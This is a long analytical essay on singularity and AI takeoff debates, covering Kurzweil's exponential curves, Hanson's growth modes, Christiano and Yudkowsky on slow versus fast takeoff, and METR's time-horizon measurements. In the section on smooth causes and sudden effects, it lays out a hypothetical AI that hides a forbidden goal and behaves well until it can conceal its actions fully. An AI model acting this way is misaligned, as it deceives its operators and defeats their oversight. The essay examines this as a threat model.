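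Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2006) drew the same exponential curve at four vertical scales, and its apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". He explained that the metaphor referred to an event horizon, so infinity was irrelevant. He also argued that absolute levels matter. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million to 80 million. The curve looked identical, but the growth affected society much more.

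For somebody who revised their plans every three years, 2^(T/D) was 8 in both periods. Kelly is right that this number doesn't single out a date. But the first period added 70,000 nodes and the second added 70 million, a difference the formula leaves out. A travel agent whose business would fail once 50 million computers were online could safely ignore every doubling until the last few. An engineer who kept the network's addresses by hand might have reached his limit at 50,000, ten years before her. Kurzweil's example therefore shows how smooth growth can cause a break, but it implies many breaks at different times. They would coincide around 2045 only if a single threshold affected almost everybody, as the arrival of superhuman machines might.

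Kurzweil could also have pointed out that Kelly's argument assumes a constant doubling time. In the curve Kurzweil fitted in 2002, the doubling time shrinks, so later periods really are different from earlier ones.

Kelly also doubted that people are clever enough to begin the process. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant but cannot build a mind better than its own, and people may have the same limitation. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack the hands and brains for technology, while people were already simulating parts of the human brain. Those simulations are encouraging, but being able to copy a mind doesn't prove that people can improve it.

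Kelly's last argument was that people inside a great transition cannot see it. He imagined a caveman trying to convince his friends round the fire that they had started talking. He expected the next hundred years to feel ordinary, with the break visible only in retrospect. This is plausible for people who take part in a slow change, but less so for people who meet a change that others have made. The New Guinea Highlanders, for example, knew at once that something extraordinary had happened.

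### Counting progress

Kurzweil measured overall progress by the rate of "paradigm shifts", meaning changes in basic technical methods, and thought this rate doubled every decade. He estimated that progress over the whole twentieth century equaled twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000. He expected the next equal amount to take fourteen years and the one after that seven.

The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, continued Kurzweil's halving of the time needed for a twentieth century's worth of technological change. After 14 years and 7 years come 3.5, 1.75 and so on, until the fifteenth period, less than thirty years after the start, lasts about eight hours. Bess thought it absurd that so much change could fit into a working day.

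If each twentieth century's worth of progress took half as long as the one before, the result would be a discontinuity, but Kurzweil's rule doesn't imply this. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive portions of that size take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The intervals roughly halve at first and then shrink more and more slowly, and they would not reach eight hours until about 2144. Kurzweil invited the misreading by giving only two rounded numbers. Even under his actual rule, a twentieth century's worth of progress would take about ten months in 2045, so a legislature that revised a law every two years would face more than twice that much progress between revisions.

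There is no obvious unit for counting paradigm shifts, however. Kurzweil argued for acceleration using charts of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The charts plot the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event occurred, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall roughly on a straight line.

The line seems to lead to a singularity at the present. Suppose milestones occur 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before 2000. Each milestone falls halfway between the previous one and 2000, so continuing the pattern would put infinitely many milestones before 2000. Kelly reproduced a version of Kurzweil's chart that the blogger Kevin Drum had extended by about thirty years, so that the singularity seemed to be happening at the time. Kelly argued that someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have found a singularity in 1800.

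Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because only a trend plotted against ordinary calendar time can be extended. He is right, but this also means that the milestone chart does not support any particular date. Kurzweil claimed only that the chart showed past acceleration.

Even that is doubtful, because people tend to remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones. Kurzweil answered that fifteen different lists showed the same trend. But Modis, who had supplied the data, explained that the lists were not independent. He had guessed the dates in one and added dates to another that had none, and the other twelve lists had heavily influenced both. Kurzweil then added another list, which averaged thirteen of the others. Even independent lists would not have removed the problem, since their authors all lived in the same era and could share a bias towards recent events.

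Modis later tested the exponential trend against what happened in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He argues that the trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His alternative puts the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The missing milestones are evidence against the exponential only if one accepts his judgement of what counts as a milestone. Someone else could reasonably choose the smartphone or the neural networks of the 2010s.

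### Curves that level off

Modis's main argument was that nothing grows exponentially for ever. Growth in nature usually follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))).

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. The rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still possible. Early on, the curve is almost exponential. It is steepest at the midpoint and then flattens.

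Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who doubts Kurzweil's timetable, grants in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil knew this. Kurzweil thought that the ceilings were very far away and that a new technology would take over whenever an old one levelled off. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replied that such a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which levels off too. He added that product generations get shorter towards the end of the larger curve. If a worker loading boxes at a computer factory notices that the product names on them change three times as often as before, the technology may be about 87% exhausted. On this theory, people may feel that change is speeding up when the technology's growth is nearing its end.

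Modis's evidence for where the ceilings lie is much weaker. In 2006 he located Kurzweil's knee in past cases such as oil production and world population, and concluded that the ceiling is usually less than a hundred times higher than the knee. But he had just shown that an exponential has no definite knee, so one chosen by eye cannot be used to tell how much growth remains.

His forecasts were also poor. He expected internet use to level off at 72% of Americans and to reach only 33% outside the United States and Europe within ten years, though he allowed for another wave of growth later. More than nine in ten Americans and over two-thirds of the world's people are now online. He thought the number of transistors on a processor would rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level. Intel's largest processor in 2012 had about three billion, while Nvidia's Blackwell, a different kind of processor,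 has 208 billion on two joined chips. He treated Windows XP as the longest-lived version of Windows, but Windows 10 went longer before its successor appeared.

A ceiling on growth wouldn't necessarily protect observers. The lily pads in Kurzweil's parable have to stop spreading when the lake is full, but by then the fish are dead. Suppose a quantity starts at 1% of its ceiling and at first doubles every year. After seven years it has grown 56-fold, compared with 128-fold if it had kept doubling. Either increase would look like a jump to a lake owner who had been away. The ceiling matters more afterwards, when growth slows and people have a chance to catch up.

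Bess's example of a limit, a nuclear explosion, has the same weakness. The chain reaction doubles repeatedly until the energy it releases blows the fuel apart and stops it. The doubling ends very quickly, but by then it has released enough energy to kill people nearby.

In the 2002 dialogue, More returned to his point that organisations are slow to benefit from new technology because they have to reorganise first. He thought such delays might postpone the singularity by two years or twenty. He also noticed that Kurzweil's model might then understate the last stages, as practice caught up with technology. Slow institutions can therefore make a change more abrupt as well as delay it. If a hospital cannot use ten years of improvements until it reorganises, and then adopts them all at once, its patients experience the decade's progress as a single step.

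### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil argued that people who fear they will lose track of the changes can merge with the machines. He expected billions of tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to work with its neurons and extend its abilities. In the 2002 chat he said that the singularity would "not appear to be a rip in the fabric" to people who merged with the technology. Vinge agreed that whether it is a discontinuity depends on the observer. Kurzweil told More that changes will always be comprehensible "to someone", though that someone may be a superintelligence.

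Merging with machines would preserve understanding somewhere, but it is less clear that the person who merged would still be the one who understood. Kurzweil expected the machine part of a mind to at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same. If the two began as equals, the machine part would have 99.9% of the total power after ten years. Something the person had acquired recently would then do most of the work of following the change. Kurzweil regarded the result as still human, but it poses the same difficulty about identity that Vinge had raised in 1998.

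Upgrades would also happen at intervals. Even if someone's implants matched the best machines when installed, the best machines available two years later would be 7.5 times more powerful, at the rate in Kurzweil's curve for 2045. Continuous upgrades would close the gap, but people would have to accept changes to their own minds faster than they could examine them. Machines might also start to redesign themselves before safe implants exist, and then nobody could merge with them in time.

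Gardner Dozois, the science fiction editor who hosted the chat, doubted that everybody would be able to keep up. Kurzweil replied that new technology starts out unaffordable and eventually becomes almost free. Falling prices help people who wait for the technology, but not those who refuse it. Kurzweil expected the superintelligences to act as "transcendent servants" to unenhanced people, using a trivial part of their capacity to meet all of those people's needs. Dozois asked why the superintelligences should bother. Vinge quoted Yudkowsky's answer, that people would have designed them "originally to like us", and Dozois wondered whether the superintelligences might change.

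If the machines remained loyal, unenhanced people could be unable to follow technology at all while their daily plans worked better than ever. They would lose the ability to check what the machines did for them. Kurzweil included a version of this in his book, in a conversation between Molly, a woman from 2004, and George, a machine intelligence from 2048. George assures Molly that she will be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, but she would have to be enhanced first. Such dependence could develop gradually, as it does when people stop doing their own accounts, and would become a sudden break only if the machines stopped helping.

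### What Kurzweil changed in 2024

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2045 as the date and repeated that growth will remain finite, but he changed his definition of the singularity. In 2005 he had defined it by what unenhanced people could not follow. He now defined it as a merger in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and gain millions of times their natural computing power, a definition that does not mention unenhanced people. He still used "singularity" as a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend the change with their present intelligence, but added that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt". On this account, people keep up by merging with computers, and the change is a discontinuity mainly for those looking ahead to it from today.

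His new figures also weaken the idea of a rising exponent. He reported that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, which is a doubling about every 16 months. The curve he had fitted in 2002 implied growth of about 220,000 times over the same period, with the doubling time falling below a year. In an interview with Science Friday, he described the same exponential gain every year for 81 years. With a steady doubling time, Kelly's objection applies in full, and any discontinuity has to come from the levels that machines reach or from what they do.

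Whether people could adapt quickly enough depends on how much their own intelligence grows compared with that of machines. If everyone's intelligence rose a millionfold by 2045 and Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of machine intelligence also came true, people's combined intelligence would be about a thousandth as powerful as the machine intelligence created that year. They would understand far more than anyone does today but might still be unable to follow the changes.

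## Predictable outcomes and fast but continuous growth, 2000 to 2024

Kurzweil believed that technology advances along a curve smooth enough to predict dates from, and also that people will one day be unable to follow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that writers on the singularity often mixed such claims together, although the strong versions conflict. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work on AI, he sorted the arguments into schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

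| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than people will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could know what they would do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
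| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and intelligence surges far past the human level |

Yudkowsky wrote that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For instance, extending the present trend in computing to 2099 means assuming that smarter-than-human machines will neither make the future unpredictable nor speed up the trend. The strong claims also have different implications for planning. A government can draw up a timetable if progress follows smooth curves, but if superhuman minds are absolutely unpredictable, no timetable can extend past the first of them. If intelligence surges, the government may know roughly what is coming but have very little time to prepare.

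Yudkowsky himself belonged to the intelligence-explosion school, and his strong version of the event horizon is stricter than the position Vinge had settled on by 1998. Sandberg and Chalmers also separated unpredictability, which Sandberg called a "prediction horizon", from machines that design better machines. Eden, however, treated unpredictability as one form of discontinuity.

Yudkowsky also expected a school of thought to do more than define the singularity. An old Extropian FAQ had defined it as the moment when technology develops fastest, and he objected that nothing follows from this. By the same standard, "prediction horizon" is only a label until someone explains why people could not predict a smarter mind. The event-horizon school has an explanation, which Yudkowsky put in terms of chess.

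### Predicting the win but not the moves

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could have played as well as it did by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot predict all of them. Yudkowsky accepted this but argued that the weaker player can still know something about what will happen.

In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he would predict the same move for either man, the best one he could find himself. He still expected Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would have counted against that belief.

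Some figures show how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. Suppose a weak player guesses a grandmaster's next move correctly 30% of the time. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in a billion trillion. To predict the result, the same person needs only the players' Elo ratings, which summarise their past games. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

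1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 points gives 91% and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The calculation requires no understanding of chess.

The forecast of a chess game's result is not contained in the guesses about its moves. *Vingean uncertainty* shows this with a thought experiment. A weak player assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The weak player has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because a strange move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason the weak player missed, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

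"Vingean uncertainty" is the page's term for this combination of less confidence about the actions and more confidence about the result. It also occurs outside games. A visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict the turns, but can predict before getting into the car that they will arrive. Unlike most forecasts, this one doesn't depend on predicting each step in turn.

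The chess example shows that people can predict an outcome without following how it comes about, which the event-horizon school assumed they could not do. It is also a better example than Finney's butterfly, which avoids people because evolution gave it a rule that happens to work. The chess player bases the forecast on what the stronger mind is trying to do, so the same method can apply to a mind that nobody has met before.

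### What the chess example requires

The forecast depends on knowing the goal. Deep Blue's programmers built it to win, and the visitor knows that the friend who is driving wants them to catch the flight. If the friend secretly wants the visitor to stay another day, his skill as a driver makes a missed flight more likely. Greater ability makes an error about goals worse. In 1998, the critics disagreed about whether anyone would know what a superintelligence wanted.

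People may be able to predict some of what a machine will do without knowing its goal. *Vingean uncertainty* describes an alien machine whose purpose nobody can guess. An observer who saw its superconducting cables could still infer that it moves electrical power efficiently, since many different goals require energy. A planner could expect such a machine to seek more energy, as Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space. But the planner could infer little from that forecast about what would happen to the people already using the energy.

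The forecaster also has to know that the stronger mind is strong enough for the task. In chess, a rating lead shows this because the human opponent is also rated. No similar record exists for tasks that nobody has attempted. If two superhuman machines with opposite goals compete, a person who knows both goals perfectly may do no better than chance at predicting the winner.

Some outcomes are beyond the control of any mind. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so after 12 bounces it has grown 244 million times, from the size of an atom to the size of a disk. A superintelligence could not predict the ball's path beyond that point. It might still win the game if it could work the flippers, because it could correct errors as they appeared.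 The chess forecast therefore applies only to outcomes that a mind can steer.

How much an observer can predict also depends on the game. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do, but knows that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces. A superhuman mind acting in the world is not limited to a fixed list of moves. At the other extreme, *Vingean uncertainty* notes that superhuman play is impossible in a simple, closed game where people already know the best strategy. Two competent adults playing noughts and crosses can predict a draw, and no machine could do better against them.

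The main weakness of "White wins" as a basis for planning is that it fits an enormous number of final positions. A given pawn is gone in most of them. People affected by a superhuman mind may be more like the pawns than the spectators, because much of what matters to them depends on the moves. Residents may correctly predict that an expert engineer will finish a railway on time and still not know whether the line will run through their houses.

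### Hanson's growth modes

Vingean uncertainty weakens the claim that people could predict nothing. Other work from the same years strengthened the separate claim that people might see a change coming and still have too little time to act. Much of this work concerned the growth of the world economy, whose record goes back much further than computers do.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years. The economic historian Brad De Long had worked out most of the estimates from population. Hanson found that three periods of steady exponential growth described the record well, with a sharp transition from foraging to farming and a much more gradual one from farming to industry. The table uses the rounded figures from his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.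 The last column applies the formula 2^(T/D) to somebody who revises their plans every two years.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Length of the transition into it | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | unknown | 0.0006% |
| Farming | about 900 years | a few thousand years | 0.15% |
| Industry | about 15 years | a few centuries | 10% |
| Possible next mode | a week to a month | about five years, or less | at least 17 million-fold |

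Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry, and Hanson assumed that a further transition would bring a similar change. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by those numbers gives about three weeks to three months, which is slower than his range of a week to a month. His range requires starting from about 6.3 years, the doubling time that the preferred model in his earlier paper gives for industry once it has fully taken over. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because even with a doubling time of three months, the economy would grow 256-fold between one revision and the next.

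In a 2016 interview with Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests About the Next*, Hanson emphasised that each speed-up of 50 times or more came within one previous doubling time. One transition took a few thousand years, roughly 1% of the preceding doubling time of 250,000 years, and another took a few centuries, about a third of the preceding 900 years.

This pattern is largely a consequence of the speed-up. Suppose a new sector that doubles every 15 years starts as a thousandth of an economy that doubles every 900 years. It needs about ten doublings, or 150 years, to match the rest of the economy, which is only a sixth of the old doubling time. If the new sector doubles 250 times as fast as the old economy, ten doublings take 4% of the old doubling time. Both sectors grow smoothly, and so does the total. The total speeds up abruptly because the new sector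 is too small to affect it much until shortly before it overtakes the old one.

A transition can be short compared with the previous doubling time but long compared with a human life. The change to farming lasted about a hundred generations, and the Industrial Revolution lasted several. People suffered greatly in both, but a parliament in 1800 could revise its laws many times before output doubled. If Hanson is right about the next growth mode, it would be the first to change the economy faster than ordinary institutions can respond, because economic doubling times have fallen more than ten-thousandfold since foraging, while people still take months or years to reach agreement.

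Hanson described how such a transition might look if it started in 2041. The growth rate that year would be 6% higher than before, so an economy that had been growing by 4% would grow by 4.24%, which nobody could distinguish from an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In his 2008 version, the economy begins doubling annually three years after the first noticeable change in growth, and it might grow a millionfold within two more years.

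Hanson thought this would only require machines that could do most mental work as well as people, whereas Vinge's argument relied on superhuman minds. Factories could build machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise human ones, the cost of those machines would fall with the price of computing, and wider use of computers would speed up their improvement. He expected organisations to put fast machine minds in important positions and to sideline slow human committees and regulators. The planners able to keep up with the economy would then be mostly machines.

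Hanson also predicted that if machines could do every task, wages would fall below what most people need to live on, while anybody who owned even a small part of the growing wealth could live comfortably. These forecasts give the results without the steps that lead to them, much like a forecast that a player will win a chess game. They might help a family decide to buy shares, but the family would have to buy them before the transition began.

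### How far to trust the next mode

Hanson generalised from only two earlier economic transitions, or three counting the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. His result also depends heavily on the choice of model. One model adds four exponential curves together, and another, which he preferred, lets old and new modes of growth help or replace each other. They fit the history almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but the first puts the next doubling time anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years, while the second puts it between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. If output doubled every four years, it would grow by only 41% between two-yearly revisions, which many institutions could handle.

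Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much output would grow in the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred model predicted only 22-fold. He concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates. His estimated dates for the next growth mode included several that had already passed, such as 1976 and 1996, and ran as late as 2162.

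Hanson's preferred model has also done badly since then. It placed the world in the middle of a slow transition towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, so growth should have been speeding up. Output instead took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" that a mode with a doubling time of days might appear within the next century. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* calls the 2008 estimate "a bit hard to swallow".

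David Roodman doubted that history consists of separate modes at all. He fitted a single equation in which larger economies grow faster, while random shocks can delay or hasten growth. Without the shocks and a smaller correction, the equation is

dy/dt = s y^(1+B),

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman's estimate of B was 0.55, which means that each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before and that output reaches infinity at a finite date. His median date was 2047. On a suitable chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions become gentle waves around a straight line.

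Roodman knew that infinite output is physically impossible. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it might grow enormously, perhaps because of AI, or collapse. Recent history also fits his curve poorly. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the successive doublings of world output since the year 0. They took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years. That can be explained as the steady pace of industry under Hanson's theory, but under Roodman's it is either a pause in the acceleration or the end of it.

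How much warning people would get depends on which of these theories is right. If growth follows a single accelerating curve, doublings of 15, 10 and 7 years would come before doublings of a few months, and planners could learn from each. If growth comes in separate modes, output can grow at the same rate for centuries until a new sector overtakes the old ones, so past growth would give almost no warning. The data may be too poor to show which theory is right. One contributor to the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled the data in detail, thought they were so bad that elaborate mathematics might be no better than informal argument.

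### Slow takeoff that leaves little time

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one without deciding which theory of history is right. In his definition, quoted by Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought that people would build very powerful AI before incredibly powerful AI, and that the less powerful AI would already transform the economy.

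World output now takes about twenty years to double, so even the four-year doubling in a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. Christiano's definition also allows a mathematical singularity. If successive doublings take 4 years, 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, the takeoff counts as slow, but output reaches infinity four years after the first doubling ends.

A less extreme calculation shows what officials might see. It follows a simple model from a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, in which AI does the same work as people, so world output is the sum of what AI and people produce. Suppose that each year AI output triples and all other output grows by 3%.

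| Year | AI's share of output at the start | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 52% |
| 5 | 49% | 100% |
| 6 | 74% | 149% |

Output more than doubles over the first four years and then doubles in the fifth, so this counts as a slow takeoff. AI output follows the same exponential throughout and never jumps. But if a legislature became concerned after the 10% growth of year 2 and took two years to pass a law, the law would pass at the start of year 5. The economy would have grown by almost 90% in those two years and would double in the law's first year.

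The label also depends on small differences in growth rate. If AI output quadrupled every year instead of tripling, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about a third of world output, and world output would have grown only about 67% over the previous four years. That would be a fast takeoff, although AI's progress would be just as smooth. The original post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, argues more generally that gradual progress in AI can appear as a sudden change in output because AI has little effect on the economy until it is almost large enough to transform it.

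*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but nobody would want to ski down. It describes a 2023 model by researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. A ministry that made plans at the 20% mark and revised them every two years would revise them only once before AI could do every job.

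Kokotajlo looked for precedents for a takeoff faster than Christiano's slow one, meaning times when world output doubled in some number of years without having doubled before in as few as four times that number. He found two. Output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000 years. Farming began during the earlier period, so both cases fit Hanson's account of a sharp transition to farming. Both also come from the part of the record where the estimates are least reliable, and Kokotajlo called the earlier case less clear.

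### Smooth causes and sudden effects

Yudkowsky attacked Christiano's reasoning in comments that became the basis for Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He agreed that one can always find a continuous part of a process, but added, "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, an almost ready pile stood in the same place and produced very little power.

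The arithmetic of the reactor supports him. If each fission triggers 0.99 further fissions on average, one fission leads to about 100 in total. At 0.999 it leads to about 1,000, and at 1.001 the expected total has no limit. A 0.2% increase in this average can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. But the physicists used measurements of the rising totals to calculate in advance when the reaction would sustain itself, so people can predict this kind of threshold if they know what to measure.

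In Yudkowsky's example from AI, there is no such warning. Suppose a system has a goal its operators would forbid. While it can hide only 95% of what its actions mean, it has a reason to behave well, because the operators would probably catch it if it pursued the goal. Once it can hide everything, it has a reason to pursue the goal. Its ability to conceal its actions may have improved smoothly, perhaps over a couple of hours, but its behaviour changes all at once, and its earlier good behaviour would have reassured the operators. The example assumes that the system has such a goal and can judge its own abilities accurately. If it sometimes overestimates them, it might act too early and reveal itself.

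Yudkowsky also pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that chimps did not evolve to be useful, whereas companies will try to make every version of AI useful, so its gains should be smoother. His reply weakens the comparison, but Yudkowsky was right that it doesn't show which small change in design made people so much more capable, or whether AI developers might come across a similar one.

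Evidence from other technologies could help show how common such jumps are, so AI Impacts examined historical trends. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered at once. If bridges had been getting 1% longer each year and a new one was twice as long as any before it, the jump would equal about 70 years of progress. Even *Foom and Doom 1*, which argues for a sudden takeoff, accepts that highly profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier, though it names a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases.

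The rarity of jumps is good evidence for Christiano's expectation that lesser versions will come first, but the measure reflects how much a change departs from its own trend, not how hard the change is to cope with. If a technology that doubles every year improved eightfold overnight, that would count as only three years of progress, although it would disrupt far more plans than the long bridge. A technology that doubles every six months without interruption has no jumps, yet it improves 16-fold between revisions two years apart. People could therefore be unable to respond in time even if historians found no jumps anywhere.

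### The last chance to act

Christiano measured takeoff by world output partly because output reflects so many other changes. Kokotajlo objected to this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that what matters to people trying to influence AI is the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to affect what happens. That point could come well before or well after output accelerates, and he thought it would probably come before.

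Output could lag for several reasons. A company might build a decisive system and use it for its own research before selling anything. Regulation and habit can keep a capable technology out of most industries for years, and reorganising a business around it may reduce output at first. Output figures also understate some kinds of progress. If AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper, a basket that cost $100 costs $55. If that half instead becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over $50, though the improvement is a thousand times larger.

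The New Guinea Highlanders passed a point of no return that would not have shown up in economic figures. Within a few years of 1930 they lost the power to decide who entered their valleys, but the main economic effects, such as the cash economy, came later. Yudkowsky imagined a more extreme case in which the world economy grows by about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. Output would then never double in a year, so Christiano's definition could not be used to classify the takeoff as slow or fast.

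Readers of Kokotajlo's post asked whether forecasting websites or the share prices of companies such as Google would give an earlier signal. Share prices can rise long before profits do, because investors pay for what they expect. But a rising price could equally mean that investors expect an ordinary profitable product, and it would not reveal a danger they had overlooked. People can ask forecasters about the danger directly, but a government would still have to act on the answers before anyone could confirm them.

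This is also why a continuous curve does not solve the planner's problem. People can catch a smooth change early only if they watch a quantity that moves soon enough and are willing to act while the evidence is still weak. In the example of AI output that triples every year, suppose the point of no return comes at the start of year 4, when AI produces a quarter of world output. A legislature that needs two years to act would have to begin at the end of year 1, when its only evidence from the output figures would be a year of 6% growth, about the same as world output growth in 2021, when economies were recovering from the pandemic.

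## Evidence on what people can follow, 2016 to 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Sam Altman wrote that the takeoff had started, but he did not expect people to experience it as a break. He argued that exponential progress is one smooth curve that looks vertical to anyone looking ahead and flat to anyone looking back. He expected people to get used to each new wonder and soon take it for granted. In the essay's opening, which Clark (2025) copied to a mailing list under the same title, Altman remarked that the approach of superintelligence is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be".

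Altman is right about the curve, but, as Kelly argued against Kurzweil, an exponential looks the same at every date, so planners cannot use its shape to judge whether the next five years will be manageable. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi complains that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be.

People can also get used to things they have stopped following, as most have with how a telephone works. Altman moved on quickly. He said that July that he was thinking about what comes after superintelligence, the first time in more than a decade that he had considered "the next thing" (Fortune, 2026).

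Better evidence comes from people who tried to measure how fast AI was improving, understand what it had produced, or work out how it was affecting firms. Where they failed, the reason matters, because more reviewers or better tools can make up for a shortage of people or time but would not help with an idea that no human mind can grasp.

### Measuring the speed of progress

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes half the time. METR first timed people with the relevant expertise. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then ran each system about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results. If a task takes people t hours and the system's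 horizon is h hours, the fitted chance of success has the form

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1, a system with a 10-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people two and a half hours, and at 9% of tasks that take them 100 hours.

In the 2025 paper, leading systems such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems with a new set of tasks. Most results fell within the earlier margins of error, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. METR later corrected some recent values downwards by up to 20%.

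Outsiders can therefore follow the growth and agree that it is fast, but these estimates lead to very different plans. Someone who revises their plans every two years should expect the horizon to grow 11-fold between revisions if it doubles every seven months, 64-fold if every four months, and almost 300-fold if every 89 days.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks were too short to measure longer horizons reliably. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust.

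Suppose, for example, that the ten longest tasks each take people 16 hours and b is 1. A system with a 32-hour horizon should complete six or seven of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon should complete eight. At the faster rate of progress, the two systems are four months of improvement apart, but the measurement fails to distinguish them reliably because luck could easily account for one extra success.

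The obstacle is mostly time. METR learns how long a task takes by having somebody do it, so a task that needs four months of full-time work takes four months to measure, however many people METR hires. Four months is about 640 working hours, or 40 times 16 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach that length early in 2028 and will then double in the time needed to measure one such task. METR could reduce the delay by starting to time long tasks years ahead or by using projects whose hours are already recorded. But an observer who waits for each result before preparing the next test will eventually fall behind.

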